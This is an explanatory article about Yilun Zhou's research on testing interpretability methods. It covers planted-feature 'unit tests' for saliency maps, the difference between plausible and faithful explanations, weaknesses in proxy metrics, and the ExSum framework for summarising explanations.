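# Yilun Zhou on testing interpretability methods before trusting them as evidence of safety

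## Why does Zhou think an explanation needs testing before it is trusted?

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that tries to show people why a model makes the predictions it does, usually by producing an explanation, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of the words that pushed the model towards labelling a film review "positive". Yilun Zhou, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people should test these explanations before relying on them, much as they test the models. Explanations are hard to test, for a reason related to their purpose, and much of the field has used substitutes for the test.

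Zhou studied at Duke University and received his doctorate from MIT in February 2023 under the roboticist Julie Shah. According to his CV, he joined Amazon as an applied scientist that January. Salesforce's staff page now lists him as a senior research scientist, and *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models debug code, also gives his affiliation as Salesforce. He develops his argument about explanations throughout his doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (2023), which combines five jointly written papers. Three concern explanations, and Zhou wrote them with Shah and, variously, Serena Booth of MIT and Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research. In the other two, Zhou, Booth, Shah and others look for inputs that make an image classifier or a robot controller behave in a particular way, so that people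 know which cases are worth explaining. The models studied are mostly image and text classifiers, not chatbots.

### The timestamp on the X-ray

Programmers use machine learning when they cannot write the rule themselves. For example, nobody knows how to write a rule that takes a grid of pixel values and returns "cat" or "dog", so a learning algorithm searches the space of all such grids for a boundary with the cats on one side and the dogs on the other. For a hard task, this boundary has a very complicated shape. The resulting model is a black box, meaning that an engineer may be able to read every number inside it and still have no idea what it responds to. Deep neural networks are the main example, but large collections of decision trees are also black boxes.

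A model can make accurate predictions by relying on the wrong feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* with a hypothetical cancer detector, an example the thesis reuses. The training X-rays come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain many more cancers, and the centre also prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of each image. The timestamp therefore predicts cancer, so a model can reach high accuracy by finding either tumours or the timestamp.

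The timestamp is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the real task. Measuring accuracy will not expose it as long as the test images come from the same two hospitals. But if the model relies on the timestamp alone, it will miss every cancer at a third hospital that prints no timestamps.

Developers who already suspected the timestamp could test for it directly by comparing the model's predictions on the same X-rays with and without the stamp. Zhou similarly says that if a mortgage model has learned racial discrimination from old lending records, testing for it is relatively easy once somebody suspects it. But developers cannot list every possible artefact in advance, so they hope explanations will reveal faults they had not thought of.

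### What an explanation computes

A local explanation concerns one prediction on one input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs or all of them. Simple models are easy to explain globally because the coefficients of a linear regression, or the branches of a small decision tree, already show how the model works. Deep networks are harder to explain globally, and as MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* reported in 2022, that difficulty has pushed much of the research towards local explanations.

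Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. An inherently interpretable model produces the explanation as it makes its prediction. In a neural rationale model, for instance, one network picks a few words from a text and a second network classifies the text using only those words, so the chosen words seem to be the explanation by construction.

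Such designs still seem to need testing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that they are preferable because their explanations are more faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) replied in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is itself a claim that somebody has to verify. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022), including Zhou, reached a similar view of rationale models and called for more rigorous evaluation of them. The network that picks the words in these models is itself a black box, and seeing which words it picked does not reveal why it picked them.

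Most of Zhou's work deals with local, post hoc explanations of one type, the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel or a word) a score for its importance to the prediction. For an image, the scores make up a saliency map, usually drawn as highlighted regions. Four common methods arrive at the scores in quite different ways:

- Gradient measures how fast the model's raw score for a class changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount. In symbols it is the partial derivative of that score with respect to the feature.
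- Occlusion removes the feature, by blacking out the pixel or deleting the word, and records how far the predicted probability falls.
- LIME, which Ribeiro helped to invent, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a linear regression to the results, with more weight on the versions closest to the original. The feature's score is its coefficient in that regression.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It approximates the average change in the prediction when the feature is switched on, taken over the possible combinations of other features already present.

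Occlusion and SHAP measure different quantities, and they can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if an X-ray has a timestamp, a tumour or both, and 0 if it has neither, with the timestamp and the tumour each treated as one feature. When an X-ray has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. SHAP averages a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features could be added. The feature added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each scores ½.

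Each method's scores are correct by that method's own definition. But a developer who looked only at the occlusion scores would conclude that the timestamp was harmless, even though this detector would report cancer in any healthy patient whose X-ray had the stamp.

Zhou and colleagues locate the problem in how people interpret attribution methods. Each method describes some mathematical property of the model's function, which people then read as "importance". That reading can be wrong even when the mathematics is sound, so it needs its own justification. They ask for minimum conditions that any useful method should meet, however it is defined, rather than insisting on one true set of scores. For example, a method should not miss features the model depends on or highlight features the model completely ignores.

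### When the map misses the fault

In the hospital example, the developers hope to train the detector, produce saliency maps for a number of X-rays, and have a person look at them. Zhou told MIT News that this is appealing because the map will show whether the highlighted pixels lie in a watermark or in an actual tumour. If the watermark in the top-left corner is highlighted, the developers should discard the model and redesign how they collect data and train on it. If the tumour is highlighted, they are inclined to conclude that the model is right for the right reason.

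All of this assumes that the map reflects how the model reached its prediction. If the map highlights the tumour while the model is using the timestamp, the person inspecting it sees what they would see if the model were sound. They have no reason to look again, and the faulty detector goes into use. In one respect the developers are worse off than if they had drawn no map, because the map appears to confirm that the model is sound. When Zhou and his co-authors planted artefacts that a model had to rely on, several saliency methods failed to identify some of them. Zhou therefore warns in his thesis against certifying a model simply because it passes this kind of inspection.

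Checking the maps before trusting them is difficult in principle. People can check a prediction by comparing it with whether the patient had cancer. To check an explanation in the same way, they would need to know independently which features the model uses, but they ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge. Zhou called this problem "circular logic" in the MIT News interview.

A faulty explanation, such as a wrong saliency map, can go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary use because no later event reveals the error, as a patient's condition eventually reveals a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have mostly relied on proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for correctness when no ground truth is available. Zhou has separate objections to how people use these metrics.

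### Looking right and being right

The other common workaround is to ask whether an explanation makes sense to people. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the standard account of why this is inadequate. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Zhou generally calls faithfulness "correctness". An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce fluent reasons for each decision, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the classifier decided. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies the distinction to a new tool that puts a language model's internal states into English.

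Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about someone like a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the model, the judge will believe it and act on it, which may be the worst possible outcome. They add that having people evaluate the explanations cannot solve this problem, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

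Even an explanation that measurably helps users may not reflect the model's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's reasoning.

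Zhou points out that a model can reach a doctor's answer by a route no doctor would take. A saliency map that agrees with medical expectations therefore resembles a doctor's reasoning, but it may not resemble the model's. He applies this argument to published work, including a cancer-prediction study by Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who compared the genes their method picked out with existing scientific knowledge. Many of the genes were known to be associated with the disease, but an accurate model could still have been relying on other signals.

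If the detector does use the timestamp, the correct map highlights a patch of the corner with no medical meaning, and a radiologist would mark it down. Scoring maps by human agreement therefore penalises correct maps in the cases where developers most need them. An odd-looking map doesn't prove there is a fault, either. Zhou told MIT News that a model that outperforms clinicians might be faulty, or might have picked up an early sign of cancer that doctors do not know about or had dismissed as irrelevant. Doctors cannot tell which is true just by comparing the map with what they expect to see.

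SmoothGrad is a milder example of the same confusion. Plain gradient maps tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered all over the image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradient maps, which gives a cleaner picture. Its inventors presented it as an improvement, but Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a saliency map ought to be smooth. If the model's sensitivity does vary sharply from one pixel to the next, the plain gradient map is more accurate. Zhou treats people's ability to understand explanations as a separate goal that matters as much as correctness, but he objects to treating a gain in legibility as a gain in correctness.

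### Better explanations

Explanations can still be useful despite these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs, which means researchers can keep finding counterexamples to every method. They thought this unproductive and asked instead for graded measures of when a method is faithful enough to be useful. Zhou's minimum conditions are compatible with this approach, since a method can meet them to different degrees, and for some kinds of feature but not others.

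In his thesis statement, Zhou calls local explanations "promising, but currently insufficient, to yield a holistic understanding of the model". Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a machine-learning and health group at MIT, puts the emphasis elsewhere. She told MIT News that explanations make both experts and non-experts overconfident in a system's advice, and that the field should put more effort into regulation and into how decision makers receive information. Zhou also urged caution, but he expected progress from matching particular explanation methods to particular uses, such as debugging or safety assurance.

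Zhou's thesis criticises feature attributions for giving each feature a single score, which works well only when each feature adds a fixed amount to the prediction regardless of the others. A detector that responds to either a timestamp or a tumour breaks that assumption. Zhou suggests collecting counterfactual explanations instead, which show how the prediction changes when the input changes, and summarising them in groups. If the detector's prediction stays the same when either the timestamp or the tumour is removed, but changes when both are removed, a summary of those results would reveal the either-or rule that single scores hide.

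## How can an explanation be checked when nobody knows how the model works?

Zhou tests explanations on models that are built to rely on a known feature. In a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, Zhou and colleagues alter a dataset so that a model can reach high accuracy only by using a feature they have planted in the data. They train a model on the altered data, confirm that it is accurate, and check whether an explanation points to the planted feature. They call this a "unit test", after the small tests programmers run on cases with known answers.

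### Planting the answer

Suppose the data are X-rays labelled "cancer" or "healthy", and none has a watermark. The researchers first weaken the link between the images and their labels by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original images predicts them. At other values, a model that sees only the original image can at best work out the old label and either keep it, which is right with probability r, or reverse it, which is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r).

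Next, the researchers plant a feature that matches the new labels, such as a watermark on every image now labelled "cancer" and on no others. A model that detects the watermark can reach 100% accuracy. They train a model in the usual way and measure its accuracy on test images altered by the same procedure. If the accuracy is above the ceiling, the model must be using the watermark. At r = 0.5 the ceiling is 50%, so a model that scores close to 100% gets nearly all its accuracy from the watermark.

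Test sets are finite, so a model could in principle beat the ceiling by luck. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, a model that ignores the watermark has an even chance on each image, and 95% accuracy means getting at least 190 right. The binomial formula gives the probability of that:

[C(200,190) + C(200,191) + … + C(200,200)] ÷ 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

This is small enough to ignore, however many models the researchers train.

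They then score the explanation. If sᵢ is the value a saliency map gives to pixel i, the attribution percentage of a region F is the share of the map's total that falls inside it:

Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over pixels in F) ÷ (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

For a near-perfect model at r = 0.5, this should be close to 100% for the region with the planted feature, whatever the region's size.

Zhou and his co-authors count every region where a planted feature could have appeared, whatever the image's class, because a model can use a feature's absence. For example, positive images might have a watermark along the top edge and negative images might have one along the bottom. A model could check only the top edge and classify an image as negative if there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that counted only the bottom watermark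 would wrongly fail it.

### Why the labels have to change

This procedure closes gaps left by earlier tests. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" that randomise a model's weights or its training labels and test whether the saliency map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't reflect what the model learned. But a map that does change might still highlight the wrong pixels.

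Other researchers had already tried planting features. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) combined objects with background scenes and compared attributions between models trained to rely on the objects and scenes to different degrees. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly matched the label, and argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset, it was accurate on the animal alone, on the background alone and on both together. The background was therefore not a safe ground truth, since a map that highlighted the dog might have been correct. They found a similar problem in the work of Yang and Kim, who expected an object that matched the label to receive high attribution even though a model could classify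 the scene from the background alone.

Blanking out the animal doesn't settle which part of an image a model uses either, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. Their procedure avoids this problem because the region they score contains every trace of the planted feature, and the shuffled labels make the rest of the image useless for predicting the label.

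### Bird photographs with planted artefacts

For the image study, the team collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of eight bird species, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, a standard image network, each on a random pair with coin-toss labels and one of five artefacts:

- blurring around the edges of the photograph
- dimming in the centre
- a stripe of shifted colour
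- a stripe of random pixel noise
- a small text watermark

They added the artefact only to images with the positive label. Seventy per cent of the models exceeded 95% accuracy, and the team tested five saliency methods on those models: Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which builds its map from the responses of the network's internal image filters.

None of the five methods was consistently near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region filled 40% of the image. Random scores would average 40%, so SHAP did provide some information. On average, it scored pixels inside the region roughly three times as highly as those outside. But its performance depended heavily on the type of artefact, which developers searching for an unknown artefact cannot know in advance.

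The maps often did better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is probably because the network predicts "negative" unless it detects a watermark. LIME can hide a watermark and measure how the prediction changes, but it can't easily add one to an image that lacks it. This weakness matters in the hospital example, where the dangerous prediction is "healthy" for a patient whose X-ray has no timestamp. Text may not even have an empty patch to highlight. In his thesis, Zhou calls this an intrinsic limitation of feature attribution.

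*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) later found a similar imbalance in a test on a language model. It edited pairs of texts and checked whether SHAP could identify the internal features affected by the edit. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for removals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The edits gave an imperfect signal, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

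Faint artefacts were a problem too. In the bird experiments, the researchers varied each artefact's visibility while keeping its region fixed, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP was worse at detecting smaller watermarks, which a developer is also more likely to miss unaided. The other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend.

The team also tracked the models during training. As accuracy rises, a model must rely more on the artefact, so the attribution percentage should rise too. It rose clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and artefact.

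In another 120 runs, they raised r from 0.5 to 1, which let the birds themselves predict the label again. No single map is correct in that case, so they used the Shapley value to divide the model's accuracy above chance between the artefact and the rest of the image. For a perfect model, the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its scores fell as expected only with watermarks and not with the other artefacts. This is weaker evidence than the r = 0.5 results, because SHAP divides up a single prediction, while the team's formula divides up accuracy over a whole dataset.

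### Reviews decided by "a" and "the"

For text, the team randomly labeled 10,000 training beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles predicted the label, and the models they trained reached over 97% accuracy.

They first examined attention, a component that gives each word a weight and combines the words in those proportions. Researchers had long disputed whether these weights count as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight, barely better than chance. One possible reason is that the network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so a neighbouring word can contain information about whether an article was "the". The model might therefore be accurate even with these weights, but a person reading them would not learn that the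 articles decided the label.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys, set at random to all "a" or all "the". The team trained each model 11 times. When the deciding articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When they came second, they received 12.0% and the decoys received 12.6%. In one early run, attention had fallen only on the deciding articles, but this pattern did not persist when the team retrained the model.

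Neural rationale models did much better on the version without decoys. A rationale model could find every article by selecting every word, so the team measured both precision (the share of selected words that were articles) and recall (the share of articles that were selected). Nearly all the models came close to the best possible result, but one tended to select the first few words of a review. With decoys, the models still selected almost only articles, but they missed some of the deciding ones and selected decoys instead, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues consider selecting a decoy more misleading than selecting an unrelated word, because it wrongly suggests that the decoy influences the classifier.

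### What high accuracy guarantees

The test depends on inferring which features a model uses from its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues dispute this inference in *AttributionLab* (2023), which cites Zhou's paper. They trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they know what it computes.

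This objection affects some of Zhou's measures more than others. If a model reads only the letters of a watermark and ignores the digits, a correct map highlights just the letters, and its attribution percentage is still 100% because the letters lie inside the region. Recall is affected more, because one article is enough to decide a review's label and the model can ignore the rest. The same assumption appears in newer benchmarks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and assumes the model's decision depends on the same pixels as the designed map.

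The image study has a different gap. High accuracy shows that the artefact determines which class the model picks, but the bird could still change the raw score without changing the class. Gradient measures how sensitive that raw score is to the input, so a gradient map that partly highlights the bird might be a correct measure of sensitivity. Zhou would presumably answer that people consult the map to learn why the model succeeds, and here it succeeds because of the artefact.

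The attribution percentage can also understate how useful a map is to a viewer, because a person may notice the artefact even when the figure is well below 100%. If the region covers 10% of an image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, the percentage is only about 53%, yet most people would probably notice the bright patch.

Another option is to change the input to a trained model and measure the effect. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this with synthetic images, tables and time series from which they can cleanly remove a component. They define the component's true importance as the resulting change in the model's output, and report significant limitations in nine common explanation methods. But this measure is a form of occlusion, so it misleadingly gives two features zero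 importance when either one is enough for the prediction. Zhou's test avoids that problem because it doesn't need to assign an exact importance to each feature.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a negative result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

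The difficulty arises with a single feature, such as the darkness of a watermark, which runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual image). Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's output. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, the score is 1, although fading the watermark slightly would not change the output. If the output instead climbs to 1 at halfway and falls back to 0 at full darkness, the score is 0, although slight fading would change the output sharply.

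The general theorem covers any class of models flexible enough to behave in this way, including ordinary neural networks. Such a model can combine any score with any behaviour near a given input. A user who relies on the score to judge whether the model is sensitive to a feature therefore cannot guarantee a better balance of false alarms and misses than random guessing would give.

This guarantee is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

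SHAP's poor result here is compatible with its first place in Zhou's study. Bilodeau's team tested whether a single pixel's score predicts the effect of changing that pixel, while Zhou's team measured how much of the map's weight falls on a whole region. A map can be unreliable about individual pixels and still put most of its weight on the correct corner, which is what someone looking for a timestamp needs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some support for scoring larger units. It proves that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the failure.

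Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. In their example, if the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten watermark pixels shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. But the user has to say which pixels to test, and the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. The method is a rigorous form of the check that developers could already run on a timestamp they suspected, and it doesn't find artefacts they hadn't thought of.

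### A dry run before the real model

Based on their results, Zhou and colleagues recommend that before analysing the real model, developers train other models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and "dry run" the planned explanation methods on them. If the methods don't highlight the known features, developers have little reason to rely on those methods to find unknown features.

The choice of planted feature greatly affects the result. In his thesis, Zhou repeats the test on a film-review classifier. LIME's precision was perfect when a single inserted word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", decided the label. It fell to 0.72 when the planted feature was a whole sentence, and to 0.63 when it was a set of small substitutions throughout the review, such as "in" for "on". Developers who tested only the single word would trust LIME far too much.

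Natural artefacts may be subtler than any of these, and they usually compete with real signals that also predict the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues get closer to that situation in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They keep the real reviews with their real labels and add 20% more examples in which special words decide the label, so the model has to learn both the task and the shortcut. To confirm that it learned the shortcut, they check that it scores almost 100% on examples decided by the special words, compared with 50% for a model trained only on the original data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the field, says this protocol is valuable because human annotations of important words cannot provide the same kind of ground truth.

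Their results suggest that a method that works well on one model or task may fail on another. One gradient method had a precision of at least 0.99 on most of the datasets with BERT, a widely used text network, but only about 0.5 on most of them with the LSTM, an older design. Another was perfect on the LSTM when one word decided the label, but dropped to 0.35 on film reviews when two words had to appear together.

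The same explanation method can give different results even on models built for the same purpose. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) found that most methods did worse on trained networks than on handcrafted ones, but that gradient methods did better on trained networks when features cancelled each other out. When a language model had a planted trigger word, a method that deletes words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger in one version of the model and 8% in another, though the second version also responded to the trigger less reliably. Lee and colleagues accept that success on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

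A dry run therefore needs to match the real case closely, using the same architecture, similar data and several kinds of artefact, some of them faint. It also needs repeated training runs, because the attention results varied so much. Zhou's team suggest using image and text generators to plant more realistic features. Developers would still have to guess what kind of artefact to plant, but that is easier than guessing the exact artefact. For example, a hospital might not suspect a timestamp but could still try planting small marks in the corners.

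Even when the retrained model closely matches the deployed one, it differs because the developers changed its labels and gave it an unusually strong cue. A failed dry run is therefore more informative than a successful one. Zhang and colleagues likewise say of their handcrafted networks that one failure disproves the claim that a method works on every model of a given type, but no number of passes can prove it.

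## Do good scores or convincing examples show that a model is understood?

Planted features can show whether an explanation method works, but only on models that developers have retrained for the test. For the model a hospital plans to use, researchers mostly use proxy metrics instead. According to Zhou, most of these metrics apply the principle that removing an important feature should change the prediction more than removing an unimportant one.

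### Scoring an explanation by deleting words

The two most widely used proxy metrics are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both start from an explanation that ranks the L words of a text x from most to least important. Let f be the model's probability for the class it predicted on the full text. Comprehensiveness deletes the words in order of rank and averages how far f falls. Sufficiency starts from an empty text, adds the words in the same order, and averages how far f still is from its original value:

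Comprehensiveness = Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)] ÷ (L + 1)

Sufficiency = Σ [f(x) − f(the top l words of x alone)] ÷ (L + 1)

Each sum runs from l = 0 to l = L. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives the sentence "The film is great" a 0.9 probability of being positive whenever "great" is present and 0.5 otherwise. If an explanation ranks "great" first, the probability falls by 0.4 at the first deletion and stays there, so comprehensiveness is (0 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.32. For sufficiency, only the empty text gets a lower probability than the full sentence, so the score is 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08. An explanation that ranks "great" last has a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.32.

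Computing these scores requires running the model on scraps of text, such as "The is". A model trained on whole sentences may respond to these scraps arbitrarily, and its responses affect the scores. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues exploited it in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), dramatically improving a model's scores on both metrics without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They could do this because the scraps look so unlike ordinary text that a model can treat them differently. A developer could therefore advertise better explanations even though users would see the same ones as before.

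Redundant features, which can hide each other from occlusion, also cause errors here. Suppose an X-ray has both a timestamp and a tumour, and the detector responds to either. Comprehensiveness helps by continuing to delete features after the first, but it can still give misleading credit, because deleting whichever of the two the explanation ranks first has no effect and the prediction falls only when the second is deleted too. For sufficiency, the timestamp alone restores the prediction, so an explanation that ranks the timestamp first and the tumour last still gets the best possible score.

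### Turning the score into a method

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Findings of EACL 2023), point out that an explanation method can search for the explanation that scores highest on these metrics. They say that such an explanation "solves" the metric. The search is possible because computing the score takes only the text, the explanation and the model's predictions, and the method already has access to the text and the predictions. A classifier can't do the same with its accuracy because researchers keep the test labels from it. Similarly, a method can't search for the highest score on a test with planted features, because it has no access to which feature the researchers planted.

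Some explanation methods get a perfect score on a metric without anyone having intended it. Occlusion, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it, does so on a metric that compares a method's scores with those effects. A researcher can also take any explanation method and define a metric that measures closeness to its output, and that method will come first. A top score is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has justified the metric separately.

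For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, only the order of the words matters. But the film reviews that Zhou and Shah used averaged 19 words, which can be ranked in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways. They used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time:

1. Try each word as the most important and calculate its contribution to the score.
2. Keep the best partial rankings, up to 100 of them.
3. Extend each with every remaining word, keep the best 100 again, and repeat until every word has a rank.

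They ran this on a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews positive or negative, and scored each explanation by its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency. Beam search scored 0.720, LIME 0.649, SHAP 0.578, plain gradients 0.218 and random rankings 0.006. Beam search still scored 0.697 when it kept only the single best partial ranking at each step, and it took roughly a tenth as long as LIME. If the score measures the quality of an explanation, there is no obvious reason to use LIME.

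The natural reply is that, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Beam search might have found quirks of the formula, or odd scraps of text that happen to disrupt the model. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways.

The searched explanations generally did well on four other proxy metrics. For example, deleting words in the order they ranked them changed the model's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. The exception was a metric on which random explanations beat every real method, scoring 0.599 against 0.423 for beam search and 0.342 for LIME. This metric adds words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in the model's output. But a good explanation ranks words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a favourable review, at the bottom, so the output dips before it rises.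 A random order mixes those words in with the rest and produces a steadier rise. Zhou and Shah concluded that the metric was flawed, and noted that earlier work had often used it without dealing with the problem.

They also shuffled the rankings with increasing amounts of random noise. If beam search had relied on a few unusual deletions, its scores should have dropped sharply. They fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics, but stayed competitive even after heavy shuffling. Beam search's explanations also agreed with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is about as well as the existing methods did. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that the classifier uses the words people would use.

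Zhou and Shah report "at most a slight" overfitting to the model and recommend their method to practitioners. That seems a fair reading of their results, though most come from one classifier. Their tests with planted features give a reason to trust the metrics themselves less. On the original classifier, plain gradients had by far the lowest combined score of any real method. But when an inserted sentence decided the label for both classes, gradients had a precision of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for beam search.

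Zhou and Shah changed the explanations of a fixed model, so their results don't conflict with those of Hsia and colleagues, who manipulated the model without changing its explanations. The scores might therefore be reasonable for comparing two explanations of the same model, but unreliable when they come from a developer who could have tuned the model to improve them.

Zhou and Shah want evaluations to move towards "demonstrable utility", meaning that giving people an explanation should make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding spurious correlations during development, auditing a model for fairness, or helping a doctor decide.

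### Correct explanations that teach nothing general

An explanation can be entirely correct even though nobody could learn anything useful from reading it. Zhou's tutorial *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2023) gives the extreme case, a complete record of the computation that produced a prediction.

In his thesis, Zhou compares two functions to separate understandability from correctness. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Cryptographers design hash functions to be unpredictable. For a one-megabyte file and a 128-bit code, an explanation could record whether flipping each of the 8.4 million input bits would flip each output bit. The reader would then have about a billion correct facts about one file, but would learn almost nothing from them about the codes other files produce.

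The other function is the linear regression y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3. Many attribution methods give x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of 5, whatever the input. One local explanation is enough to learn that x₁ matters twice as much as x₂ everywhere. Zhou expects neural networks to lie between the two functions. How much we can learn from a local explanation therefore depends heavily on the model, and a better explanation method can increase this only to a limited extent.

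People tend to generalise anyway. When the highlighted words in a few reviews make sense, they conclude that the model responds to positive words and ignores filler. Zhou thinks this is roughly like inferring a model's accuracy from one correct prediction, which nobody would do.

### Testing the generalisation

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, a paper presented at NAACL, propose writing each generalisation down as a rule and testing it on a whole dataset. A rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attribution scores should fall. ExSum, short for "explanation summary", then measures three things:

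- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores really fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the score of a word picked at random would fall in that range.

The sharpness measure is needed because anyone can make a rule valid by widening its range. Attribution scores in this study run from −1 to 1, so a rule that predicts a score between −1 and 1 is always valid but uninformative.

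The main example is a review that calls a script "still memorable for some great one-liners" despite a shaky plot. The classifier correctly labels it positive, and SHAP gives "memorable" the highest score, 0.48, while "for" gets −0.02. This example doesn't show that strongly positive words generally push the prediction up strongly. Words that people rate as more positive than "memorable" make up 1.6% of the words in the dataset, and only 3.1% of them score between 0.48 and 1.

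The range must be widened to −0.01 to 1 to reach a validity of 90.4%. Sharpness then drops from 99.8% to 28.6%, which means that about 71% of all words' scores would fall in the range anyway. The wider range supports only the much weaker claim that strongly positive words rarely count against a positive prediction. The guess that filler words such as "the" and "of" score between −0.05 and 0.05 does only somewhat better, as it is right 64% of the time.

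Reading more examples gives only limited help in understanding a model. Zhou and colleagues simulated people who read 1, 10 or 30 explanations and derive rules from them in different ways. With 10 explanations, only one approach reached 80% validity, and only for filler words. Rules that started from a prior belief about how the model works did badly because the beliefs were often wrong. Giving every word its own range worked better, but after 30 explanations it produced more than 500 rules, with quite different ranges for similar words.

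The researchers then wrote their own summary, using 300 sentences to develop nine rules for groups such as negations, people's names and strongly negative adjectives. They tested the rules on 1,910 other sentences. Together the rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4% on the new sentences. The sharpness was 26.2%, so scores picked at random would have satisfied the rules about 74% of the time. Zhou and his co-authors call this "only a crude understanding". They found similar results for a second model, which judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Validity there was 90.0%, compared with about 71% for random scores.

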